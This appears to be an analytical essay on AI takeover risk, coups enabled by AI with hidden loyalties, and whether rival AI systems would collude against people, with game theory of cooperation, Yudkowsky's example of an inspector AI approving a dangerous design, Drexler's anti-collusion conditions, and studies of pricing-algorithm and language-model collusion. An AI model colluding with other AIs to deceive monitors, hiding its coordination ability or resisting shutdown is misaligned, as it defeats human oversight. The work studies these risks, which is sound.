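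The proposal has some advantages. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, and rivals would want to stop a project whether they feared that its owners would dominate them or that its AI would escape. But critics doubt that states could monitor their rivals' progress well enough. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, argued that intelligence agencies would have to judge progress from outward signs such as chips and buildings, so they could miss a breakthrough in algorithms or attack a project that was no threat. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work", found the comparison with nuclear weapons weak because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but nobody has said which improvement to an AI should trigger an air strike.

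Sabotage must also come early. A nuclear state can retaliate after being hit, but a state that waits until its rival's AI is overwhelming may have no way left to threaten that rival. This pushes governments to strike on weak evidence, and the target might respond with a conventional or nuclear attack. The target can also restart a damaged project. These criticisms weaken the case for relying on sabotage, but states would have an incentive to attempt it even if none adopted it as a doctrine.

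A rival could also steal the leader's model. Theft would narrow the gap without a war, but Christiano told Patel in *We could be 12 months away from AIs* (2026) that he considers it one of the main dangers. If a company builds a very powerful AI and holds it back because it isn't safe, the AI or the methods behind it may well leak. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that the company would then be level with a competitor even less able to proceed safely, and could no longer risk pausing.

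### A nuclear monopoly and three conquests

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but it did not dominate the world. Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons, but President Truman never issued such an ultimatum. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 even though only the United States had the bomb.

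Part of the reason is that the advantage was smaller than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and the Soviet army in Europe was far larger than the forces facing it. In 1949 an American military committee concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities would not by itself bring about a surrender. Many Americans were also tired of war. Their leaders had some moral reluctance to kill millions of civilians, which an AI might not share.

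In Mint in September 2026, Cornell University economist Kaushik Basu drew a different lesson from the same years. He noted that atomic bombs were used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them, and claimed that restraint took hold only after other countries had the bomb. He thinks the same may apply to AI, and that America therefore shouldn't rush ahead even if it can't reach an agreement with China.

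The first half of his argument is correct, but it rests on one case, the atomic bombings of August 1945, which came at the end of a world war. The monopoly lasted four more years and nobody used the bomb again in that time, so restraint began before the balance did. The balance also depended on each side being able to retaliate. If AI could disable an enemy's weapons before they were launched, two AI powers would each have a reason to strike first.

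*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects predictions that a leader in AI could dominate its rivals. Its AIs might break into the systems that control an enemy's missiles, build thousands of interceptors for each missile, or fill the battlefield with false information. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. The leader would have to stop nearly every missile, because a single missile submarine that escaped could destroy many of its cities. That threat should deter a government, but it would deter an AI only if the AI needed those cities or the power stations around them.

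Amadori and colleagues also quote a more alarming comparison from "Superintelligence Strategy", which likens the only state with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Kokotajlo examined such conquests in a 2020 essay, "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover". Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. Afonso de Albuquerque took several of the most important ports on the Indian Ocean for Portugal with a small fleet. Kokotajlo concluded that a group with a tiny share of a region's resources can take over the region if it has somewhat better technology and more experience of conquest and diplomacy. European diseases greatly helped Cortés and Pizarro, but not Afonso, whose opponents had already been exposed to them.

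Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés at the siege of the capital, and most of them expected to gain from an Aztec defeat. The case therefore shows that an outsider can recruit some of its future subjects to defeat the others, not that 500 men can beat an empire alone. That kind of recruitment is the failure that would matter most for a balance among AI companies or states. An AI trained on most of what people have written would also understand its potential allies much better than Cortés understood his.

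The comparison exaggerates the danger in other ways. The Spanish had a home country that the Aztecs couldn't reach and that kept sending ships, while today's AIs run on machines that people own, power and repair. Afonso's conquests were also limited, since Portugal controlled ports and sea routes but not the large states inland, and other Europeans later took much of what it had won. His case shows that someone can gain power quickly against the odds, but it is weak evidence that they can keep it, as domination requires.

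### People who seize power with AI

These conquerors were all people, and people could use AI to dominate others even if no AI had aims of its own. Basu considers this more realistic than AI escaping human control. He fears that a few very rich people will use their AI systems to set up something like a worldwide North Korea, and he proposes a special tax on their wealth.

Coups have always needed many helpers. When Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, some of their troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. It describes three ways in which a small group might prepare:

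- A head of state or company replaces soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only the leader.
- Someone trains a hidden loyalty into an AI, which then spreads through the government and the army while appearing to serve them.
- A few people get exclusive use of AIs that are far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking.

Competition among developers helps most against exclusive access to powerful AI, because other companies could offer similar abilities to the courts, the legislature and the opposition. It may also help with hidden loyalties if rival companies inspect one another's models. But it does little about AIs built to obey a leader. A president could buy obedient AI soldiers from five competing suppliers, and the competition would only make them cheaper. That risk calls for AIs that refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. Forethought recommends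 this, along with audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of powerful abilities.

The Planned Obsolescence essay on whether a company could overpower nations is mainly about exclusive use. It considers two ways a company that leads after an intelligence explosion might gain power. The company might sell its AI to the army and the police while training it to serve the chief executive, in effect as if the government were staffed by foreign double agents. Or it might sell nothing and use its AI workforce to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

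The essay argues against trying to keep several companies evenly matched, because this would be hard to engineer and a tight race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. It proposes two laws instead. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally, and the second would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would need to check compliance with both. The first law would prevent a secret lead, but it would also have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos to anyone who wanted it, including thieves. A better version might give the government, other developers and a wide range of defenders access before the general public.

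For now, governments are still much stronger than AI companies, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. A company would have to build up the means to resist a state while that state watched, and officials could cut its electricity or arrest its directors. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could seize power slowly. It is less reassuring if officials already depend on the company's AI to tell them what is happening, or if officials are planning the coup themselves.

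### A lead that the developer does not control

All these plans assume that the AI does what its owners want. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the main disagreement between people who expect the first developer to dominate the world and people who expect humanity to lose control. The two groups roughly agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. If the second group is right, the developer that wins the race gains nothing, because it can't control its AI any more than anyone else can.

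A lead large enough to dominate the rest also changes the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the standard argument as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

Now suppose that every race carries a 50% risk of an AI takeover, which is worth 0 to both countries. Racing alone is worth 2 on average, less than the 3 from holding back together. If the other country is going to race anyway, racing is worth 1 and holding back is still worth 0. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. With these numbers, neither country gains by abandoning mutual restraint once the risk exceeds 25%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their figures only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold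 matters little, but the result agrees with their conclusion that racing makes sense only against an opponent who is certain to race.

### Christiano's lectures

Christiano is well known for expecting gradual AI progress, but in his Hinton Lectures in November 2026 he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. After a takeover, he said, people would be no more able to stop the AIs than a private citizen is to stop the American army. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, according to the transcript from Christiano and Wiblin. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation two months before the lectures but was speaking only for himself.

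His estimates had risen quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15% within three. A week after the lectures, he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. One reason was that AIs now acceptably completed around 40% of the jobs in a test of freelance work, up from fewer than 2% a year before. These jobs take people about ten hours. Another was that AI had, in his view, advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. He stressed that his percentages were subjective opinions and that no model had produced them.

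In the second lecture he described the advantages that AIs would have in a conflict with humanity. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports him saying that if progress continued as it had since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AIs that think much faster than people and surpass the best of them at everything. They could attack computer systems, manipulate people, design new weapons, and take over robots, drones and infrastructure. The evidence is strongest for computer attacks. The others depend much more on AIs that don't exist yet, and new weapons and robots would also take time to build.

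His most useful point for judging a balance of power is that an AI fighting a company or a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other. If the government tried to shut it down, the AI could spread confusion. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him explaining that a person in the street wouldn't know whether AIs were causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing its power. Some governments and companies really would abuse AI, so the suspicion would often be reasonable. Resistance could then fail because people disagreed about whom to resist, even if they had more than enough strength to win.

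Competition would also make it harder to stop, because people who switched off their AIs would be at a disadvantage against companies and countries that kept theirs running. Christiano thinks one of the most likely ways to reach an extremely bad situation is for the United States to decide that further development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the technology. He wants developers to slow down immediately, which he described as "not training GPT-7", until they and governments are better able to slow down later.

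He argued that the July attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles or have the ambition to take over completely. He told Patel that humanity might find it hard to recover if the model were much more capable. Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with him, suspects that many people don't believe this last step, and lists several ways such an attempt could end well. The AI might get the score it wanted and stop, decide that the attempt was too risky, or be caught before the damage was irreversible.

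Altman's old reply also applies, since people would have AIs of their own. A government attacked by a swarm of agents could use other agents to trace the attackers, repair the systems they had broken into and tell the public what was happening. Christiano's list of advantages compares AIs with unaided humans. Defenders would have most of those advantages too if their AIs were about as capable as the attackers' and stayed loyal to the people using them.

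## Why rival AI systems might or might not join forces

People who use AIs to defend themselves are trusting those AIs not to change sides. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between a single AI that could take over on its own and a set of AIs that could take over only by coordinating. Preventing the first situation can create the second, because the only effective defence against a superintelligent AI may be other superintelligent AIs. If people use three AIs to hold back a fourth, no AI can take over alone, but the four together may be stronger than everyone else. Competition then protects people only if the four can't or won't make a deal.

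### When cooperation pays

The standard model of such deals is the prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used for the race between two countries. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If two self-interested players play only once, both defect and get 1 each.

They can do better if they keep meeting. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. A player who values each round at a fraction d of the round before it gets 3/(1 − d) in total by always cooperating. Defecting at once brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation pays at least as well when

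d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player scores 5 for defecting alone, each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a single defection ends cooperation permanently. Players then have reason to keep cooperating only if d, the weight they give the next round's score relative to the current one's, is at least 0.5. At d = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 in total and defecting 9. A high chance that the relationship will end lowers d. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

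The formula explains why a wholesaler keeps delivering good fish to a restaurant that could stop buying. It also explains how two wholesalers can keep their prices high at the restaurant's expense. It includes only the two players' payoffs, so it works the same way whether their cooperation helps other people or harms them. Economists call it collusion when agents who ought to compete with or check each other cooperate at a third party's expense. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) applies this to AIs whose developers have them check one another. If each AI is tempted to report the other but both do better when neither reports, "cooperation" means that both keep quiet.

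The people being robbed can change the payoffs by rewarding an informer. If the reward raises T from 5 to 9, the threshold for d rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Competition authorities use the same idea when they waive penalties for the first cartel member to confess. For this to work with an AI, people would have to offer something the AI wants, and the AI would have to believe that they would deliver it.

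Repeated interaction does little to sustain cooperation in a joint takeover, because the betrayal that matters may happen only once. Suppose AI A has 45% of all fighting strength, AI B has 30% and people have 25%. If A and B defeat the people without losses, A can then turn on B. By the conflict formula with m = 5, A would win 88% of the time, and B could not punish it afterwards. B would have a better chance fighting beside the people, since together they would beat A 73% of the time. B should therefore join A only if A can commit in advance not to attack B, and most arguments for an AI coalition are about how AIs might make such commitments.

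### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program reads the other's code before it chooses. Two programs are in a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. His example program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Anyone who submits a different program against it gets a payoff of at most 1 instead of 3, so two copies of it are in equilibrium and cooperate even if they meet only once. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

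*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a sturdier program called FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it as long as its rules of proof are sound, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for proof about the other. In fact they cooperate:

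1. If a proof exists that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same is true the other way round.
2. So if a proof exists that both cooperate, both do cooperate. The rules of proof are strong enough to prove this sentence.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, applies to any statement for which the rules can prove "if this has a proof, it is true". For every such statement, the rules can also prove the statement itself.
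4. The rules can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and they need only search proofs up to some large maximum length. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. People would be in the same position as the program that always cooperates if they relied on AIs so heavily that they kept cooperating whatever the AIs did.

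To make such a deal, each real AI would have to see the other's code, know that this code is actually running, and work out from it what the other will do. Companies guard their models' trained parameters, and an AI could show a harmless copy of itself while running something else. The parameters are also an enormous list of numbers, and nobody can yet use them to prove even a simple claim such as "this AI will cooperate". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explores using language models to interpret code approximately. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models score above 85% on a test of reasoning about game-playing programs, but those programs are ordinary code, which is far easier to read than a neural network.

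An AI that verifies another's promise by reading its code can also rely on that promise only until the other AI changes. If a developer retrains it or new instructions change its goals, the earlier proof no longer applies.

AIs may not need perfect knowledge of one another to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponent, much as two agents might know that they come from the same company but little else. In their experiments, giving the programs more information increased both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread at the expense of others. A developer could therefore make collusion harder by limiting what its AIs learn about each other. The experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size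 among real AIs. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when programs have full information about each other, so AIs that could make a deal might not make one.

### A successor that both trust

Two AIs could instead build a third AI whose goals combine theirs and hand it all their resources. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this as an obvious goal for superintelligent AIs. Neither could then betray the other, because neither would have anything left to fight with. This would solve the problem Fearon identified between countries, where a rising power can't credibly promise to keep a treaty once it is stronger. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs design a joint AI called Consensus-1 to enforce their treaty.

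The usual proposal is that the successor should pursue a weighted sum of the two goals:

w × U1 + (1 − w) × U2

U1 and U2 measure how well the successor satisfies each AI, and w is the first AI's share of the bargaining power. Suppose w is 0.6 and the two AIs have 100 units of resources to divide. Suppose also that U1 and U2 are the logarithms of what each AI receives, so each cares less about extra resources the more it already has. The successor then gives 60 units to the first AI and 40 to the second.

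The formula works badly for the single-minded AIs that often appear in these arguments. Suppose one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and has a weight of 0.6, while the other wants as many staples as possible and has a weight of 0.4. If a unit of metal makes equally many of either, each unit adds more to the sum as paperclips, so the successor would make only paperclips. The staples AI would refuse this and insist on a fixed split, or on a lottery that gave it everything 40% of the time. Both alternatives are possible, but they require the AIs to agree on much more than a set of weights.

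Each AI would also have to state its own goals exactly, build a successor that had them, and make sure the other had not tampered with the design. This is the alignment problem, which people haven't solved. *A Common-Sense Case* assumes that superintelligent AIs would solve it, but concedes that each might still try to sabotage the successor while they were building it. AIs that had not solved it would have the same reason as people to fear a powerful successor. An AI whose goals changed with its instructions would have no fixed goals to write into the agreement. An AI that expected to be much stronger next year would want to delay the agreement to get a larger share.

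### Copies that decide alike

Copies of one model might not need a contract to cooperate. If they all want the same outcome, they have no dilemma to solve. Cooperation is harder when each copy wants something for itself, such as a high score on its own task. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate even in a single game. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". Two good students who do the same sum get the same answer. Similarly, a player who is sure that its copy will choose as it does is choosing between 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect.

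The players don't have to be certain that they will make the same choice. If the other player makes the same choice with probability q, a player expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperation is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Many decision theorists reject this calculation. They argue that choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the copy to cooperate, and that defecting leaves the chooser better off whatever the copy does. Barasz and colleagues call the claim that similar minds are enough for cooperation controversial, "to say the least". Nobody knows which argument a trained AI would follow, although Duclaux and colleagues mention reports that some agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ended their own runs to get information for others.

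Copies of an AI system also have to be alike in the decision at hand. If a company uses one copy to write software and another to find faults in it, the two have different instructions and information, and perhaps different rewards. They may give the same answers to most questions but still disagree about whether to hide a fault.

*A Common-Sense Case* argues that even AIs from different developers would end up thinking alike, because some ways of reasoning are better and every superintelligence would find them. It compares the AIs to two old friends whom the police question separately. Each can guess the alibi the other will invent, but a third suspect, who stands for humans and doesn't know the other two, gives a different story and gets caught. This is less convincing than the argument about copies. Good reasoners with different goals and information should often reach different decisions,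 and guessing an alibi is much easier than guessing when to start a takeover and how to divide the gains.

### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

In point 34 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list for MIRI of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that people can't join agreements between superintelligences because they can't reason reliably about the AIs' code. If 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, he would expect them to cooperate with one another and leave people out.

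Yudkowsky's point 35 is about using one AI to check another. In his example, an AI whose hidden goal is to make staples designs microscopic machines, and an AI whose hidden goal is to make paperclips inspects the design. The designer doesn't know the inspector's goal, but it can commit itself to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves a dangerous design. The inspector verifies the commitment and approves the design. In a version without such commitments, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its plans, and a superhuman inspector can see that this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the inspector. Yudkowsky concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent".

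Whether the inspector accepts the offer depends on what it could get by refusing. If people could credibly promise it 1% of everything for an honest report, an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would still accept an offer of half the universe if the plot had more than a 2% chance of success. An AI with modest wants, such as to go on running and do its job, would gain little from the rest of the universe and should report the plot. The example is strongest for AIs with unlimited ambitions, and it applies only if AIs can verify each other's commitments, which no existing AI can do.

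*A Common-Sense Case* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on code reading or unusual decision theory. Powerful groups that hate each other often still combine against weaker ones, as oligarchs do when they share out a country's wealth. The essay attributes this to how often they talk to each other. It imagines a member of a tribe who tries to play two colonial powers off against each other by offering one an attractive chance to trap its rival. But the two powers meet each other far more often than they meet him, and the one he approached uses hints about his offer to gain small advantages in those meetings. The rival works out his plan and makes a better offer, and the two powers make a deal at his expense. AIs that could exchange thousands of messages while a person read one would have a much larger advantage of this kind over people.

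Rival powers have sometimes joined forces at the expense of weaker parties, but not always. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European rivals agreed on rules for claiming African territory without including any Africans. In the same period Siam, now Thailand, lost much land to Britain and France but kept its independence, partly because each preferred a buffer state to having the other on its border. A weaker party can sometimes survive between stronger rivals that distrust each other, if both rivals benefit from keeping it there.

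### Whether AIs would side with people

Some of the AIs might want to protect people. A commenter under *A Common-Sense Case* argued that partly aligned AIs would naturally form a coalition around human interests, as the democracies did in the Second World War, while the other AIs would form only an alliance of convenience. *The polarity problem draft*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues similarly that if developers have a 10% chance of aligning a superintelligence, a world ruled by one AI is safe about 10% of the time. In a world of many AIs, about 10% would speak up for people, and humanity might survive if that minority was large enough.

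The benefit of having many AIs depends heavily on how many allies people need. If each of 20 AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, at least one is aligned 88% of the time, but at least five are aligned only 4% of the time. Having 20 AIs is therefore much safer than having one if people need a single ally, but more dangerous if they need five. If all 20 have similar training and are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance is 10% in both cases, the same as with one AI.

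Hanson doesn't think people would need AIs with especially kind goals. In an exchange with Kokotajlo, he said he could believe that AIs would become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Humans easily out-coordinated horses, but horses did not build humans or bring them into horse society as the servants of particular horses, whereas AIs start out working for particular people and firms. So he sees no reason to expect the main division to be between humans and AIs. A bank and its AIs might oppose a rival bank and its AIs, just as wars usually have people of every class on both sides.

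Kokotajlo agreed that building the AIs gives people a huge advantage, but only if they use it to align the AIs or limit what they can do. He answered with a story about an island called Atlantis, which European explorers discover in 1500. High cliffs protect it from invasion, so Europeans come only as traders, craftsmen and servants, on terms the islanders choose. A religious law forbids the islanders to learn how European technology works, so they stand for people who can't keep up with AI research. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the islanders 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks that long before then, the islanders should have feared losing their rights or their lives.

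The story is a good answer to the idea that a group that starts as a servant will stay harmless. It is a weaker answer to Hanson's doubt about coalitions, because it treats the Europeans as one side. Real English and Portuguese settlers would have competed for the islanders' favour, at least while the islanders still had something to offer.

Kokotajlo also gave reasons to think AIs would coordinate better than people. Human coordination is far from perfect, so AIs should eventually surpass it as they surpass other human skills. They might use methods that people can't, such as reading code. People have become better at coordinating over the centuries, and he expected AI to continue the trend. He thought that even without these advantages, slightly smarter and more rational humans could probably organise a successful coup. These reasons bear on whether AIs could act together, whereas Hanson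 was asking why they would choose each other as partners. Kokotajlo accepted that developers might be able to train AIs to be bad at coordinating by rewarding them for betraying one another, but he didn't expect this to happen by default.

### Designing against collusion

Drexler, the engineer who predicted many narrow AI services, thinks people can prevent collusion by choosing how they use AIs. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he restates an argument that he first discussed with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990. Several AIs compete to propose a plan, others compete to find its faults, people choose, and specialised agents carry out the steps while separate systems monitor them. No part of this arrangement has to be trustworthy by itself. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

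| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs |
| The plot works even if some AIs refuse | One refusal ruins the plot |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Few channels, with limits on what passes through them |
| Repeated dealings in which each sees what the others do | Single decisions that the others can't observe |
| All of them know the situation | They lack knowledge of the situation |

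Whether adding AIs makes a plot harder to carry out depends partly on whether one refusal can stop it. Suppose each AI in a plot has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, and one report is enough to stop it. The plot stays secret 77% of the time with five AIs, 36% with 20 and less than 1% with 100. But if the 20 AIs are copies that all make the same choice, it stays secret 95% of the time. If a plot needs only a critical mass of members, adding AIs can help the plotters by giving them more potential recruits. One of Drexler's readers made this point about dictators, who keep their inner circles small because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to find enough supporters.

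Drexler would also count several copies of an AI system as a single source of advice. He suggests that people could deny the copies a shared clock, so that they could not time a joint action, and could rerun a saved copy under many slightly different conditions to see whether its answers changed.

Replying to an earlier version of the argument, Yudkowsky called it arrogant to expect 20 much smarter minds to defect against one another when all of them would gain by cooperating. He thought each could estimate how the others thought and cooperate with those likely to do the same. Their goals could differ, as long as they were not exact opposites. Two AIs that want different universes would still both rather have an even chance of getting their way than have people switch them off.

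Drexler replied that he had claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing one that failed would not refute him. Yudkowsky conceded that some sets of superintelligences would not cooperate, and that people might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating. He asked what those weak AIs could do to stop someone else's stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that they could help plan and build strong physical defences while the defenders still had far more resources than any attacker. Yudkowsky also thought it dangerous to train AIs to catch each other lying, because the AIs would have to become experts in deception. He considered it less hopeless to build one AI that thought only about a narrow engineering problem.

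Drexler's argument that collusion is avoidable is stronger than the opposing one, but his safeguards depend on careful design, which competition between firms doesn't automatically produce. Companies sell agents that remember past work and communicate over the internet, and many of those agents are copies of a few leading models. A firm that cut its agents off from one another might have a safer product but fewer customers. Drexler replies that firms already have good commercial reasons to use varied critics and limited communication channels, because these improve the answers. That is plausible for a company checking a bridge design, but less so for one whose agents constantly have to negotiate with other companies' agents.

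Carlsmith also thinks preventing coordination between AIs is an important and neglected defence, at least when the AIs are only somewhat superhuman. He thinks it would be difficult with highly superintelligent agents working in ways people couldn't follow. People could reduce the danger by relying less on AI agents for protection and more on security software whose properties they can check themselves, AI tools that don't act as agents, and technologies that favour the defender.

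### How well AIs coordinate when people hand over control

Barnett accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people do. He expects this ability to grow gradually and to differ between AIs, and points out that current AIs can't merge into a single agent. He argues that people will probably hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than humans and still far from perfect, so people would never face a flawless coalition while they were in charge. If AIs began combining into ever larger groups, people would notice and could stop before the harm became extreme. He adds that even powerful agents often gain more by working within the law than by fighting. In his view, a group that coordinates unusually well doesn't necessarily bring down the legal system, though this leaves open how far the law would protect people.

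The problem is easier if AIs get better at coordinating gradually, because a clumsy early attempt at collusion would warn people. But the AIs wouldn't have to coordinate flawlessly to succeed. Army officers with ordinary human abilities have carried out many successful coups, and they only had to coordinate better than the people trying to stop them. People might also fail to notice the improvement, because AIs planning to act together would have good reason to hide how well they could do it, and existing tests measure coordination less well than they measure skill in mathematics or programming.

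Barnett's argument also covers only the period before people hand over control. Afterwards, AIs would presumably keep getting better at coordinating, and people could do much less about it. This may not trouble Barnett, who expects people to lose most of their influence peacefully anyway, but it matters to anyone who hopes competition will keep people in charge.

### A takeover without an agreement

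AIs could also overwhelm people without making a deal. Carlsmith describes AIs that escape from different companies and seize power separately, perhaps without knowing about one another. They could even be fighting among themselves. Cutting off communication between AIs, as Drexler suggests, would not prevent this.

A takeover by many AIs would require them to act within a fairly short time, which is unlikely if their decisions are unrelated. But a war or natural disaster could make an attempt more promising for all of them at once. One AI's attempt could also prompt others to act. They might expect people to impose tighter controls if it failed, or want a share of the gains if it succeeded, and some might join the first AI without having planned anything with it. If a second AI escapes six months after the first, people may already have contained the first and fixed the weakness it used,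 but if it escapes within days, they would have to fight both at once.

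## Evidence on AI systems colluding and coordinating

Nobody can test whether superintelligences would form a coalition, but economists and AI researchers have observed how simpler systems interact. They have studied price-fixing most closely.

### Pricing algorithms

In "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists put two learning programs in charge of rival firms in a simulated market. Each program tried prices at random at first and gradually came to prefer those that had earned it the most. It could see what both firms had charged in the previous round, but the programs had no other way to communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The economists measured the outcome with an index:

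Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π is the average profit each firm made, πN is what it would make under ordinary competition, and πM is what it would make if the two firms acted as a monopoly. The index is 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In the main experiment, each firm would have earned about 0.22 a round under competition and about 0.34 in a cartel. The programs reached an index of about 0.85, or a profit of 0.32.

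When the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices within a few rounds. Real cartels punish cheating in much the same way, which suggests that the high prices weren't just a result of the programs learning badly. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, and the index fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

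Repeated-game theory helps explain why collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. If n identical sellers form a cartel, each gets 1/n of the profit. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all the profit for one round, and then competition reduces everyone's profit to zero. The cartel therefore holds only if d, the weight a seller gives to each round's profit relative to the previous round's, is at least 1 − 1/n. This minimum is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten.

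Later research suggests that Calvano's result depends heavily on the kind of algorithm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that an important class of learning algorithms reliably reaches the competitive outcome. In its simulations, most other common algorithms did too. Prices stayed high only when all the sellers used the same version of certain algorithms, and this effect disappeared as the number of sellers grew. On this evidence, having many competitors is a good protection against high prices, though a weaker one if they all use the same software.

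Some evidence also comes from real markets. In "Algorithmic Pricing and Competition" (2024), Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. The software did not raise profit margins at stations without local competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. The economists could not observe what the programs were doing, and had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices.

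### Language models as sellers

In "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer replaced the simple programs with copies of GPT-4. Two copies set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each saw past prices and its own profits, and could leave notes for itself. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but prices settled above the competitive level. When the copies were reminded that lower prices usually sell more, they lowered their prices, but not to the competitive level. In their notes, the copies often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war.

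This result is more worrying than Calvano's because the language models needed far fewer rounds and a company could easily write such instructions without intending to break the law. But both sellers were the same model, so they may have predicted caution from each other only because they reasoned alike.

Communication seems to make collusion easier, as Drexler's list of conditions suggests. In "Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions" (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues had language models act as sellers in a simulated auction, and the sellers colluded more when they could message each other directly. Their tendency to collude also varied between models and changed when the researchers added oversight or pressure from a superior.

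The best evidence on models from different developers comes from Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs. In the solo version, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The instructions reward profit, and the models decide for themselves whether to cooperate.

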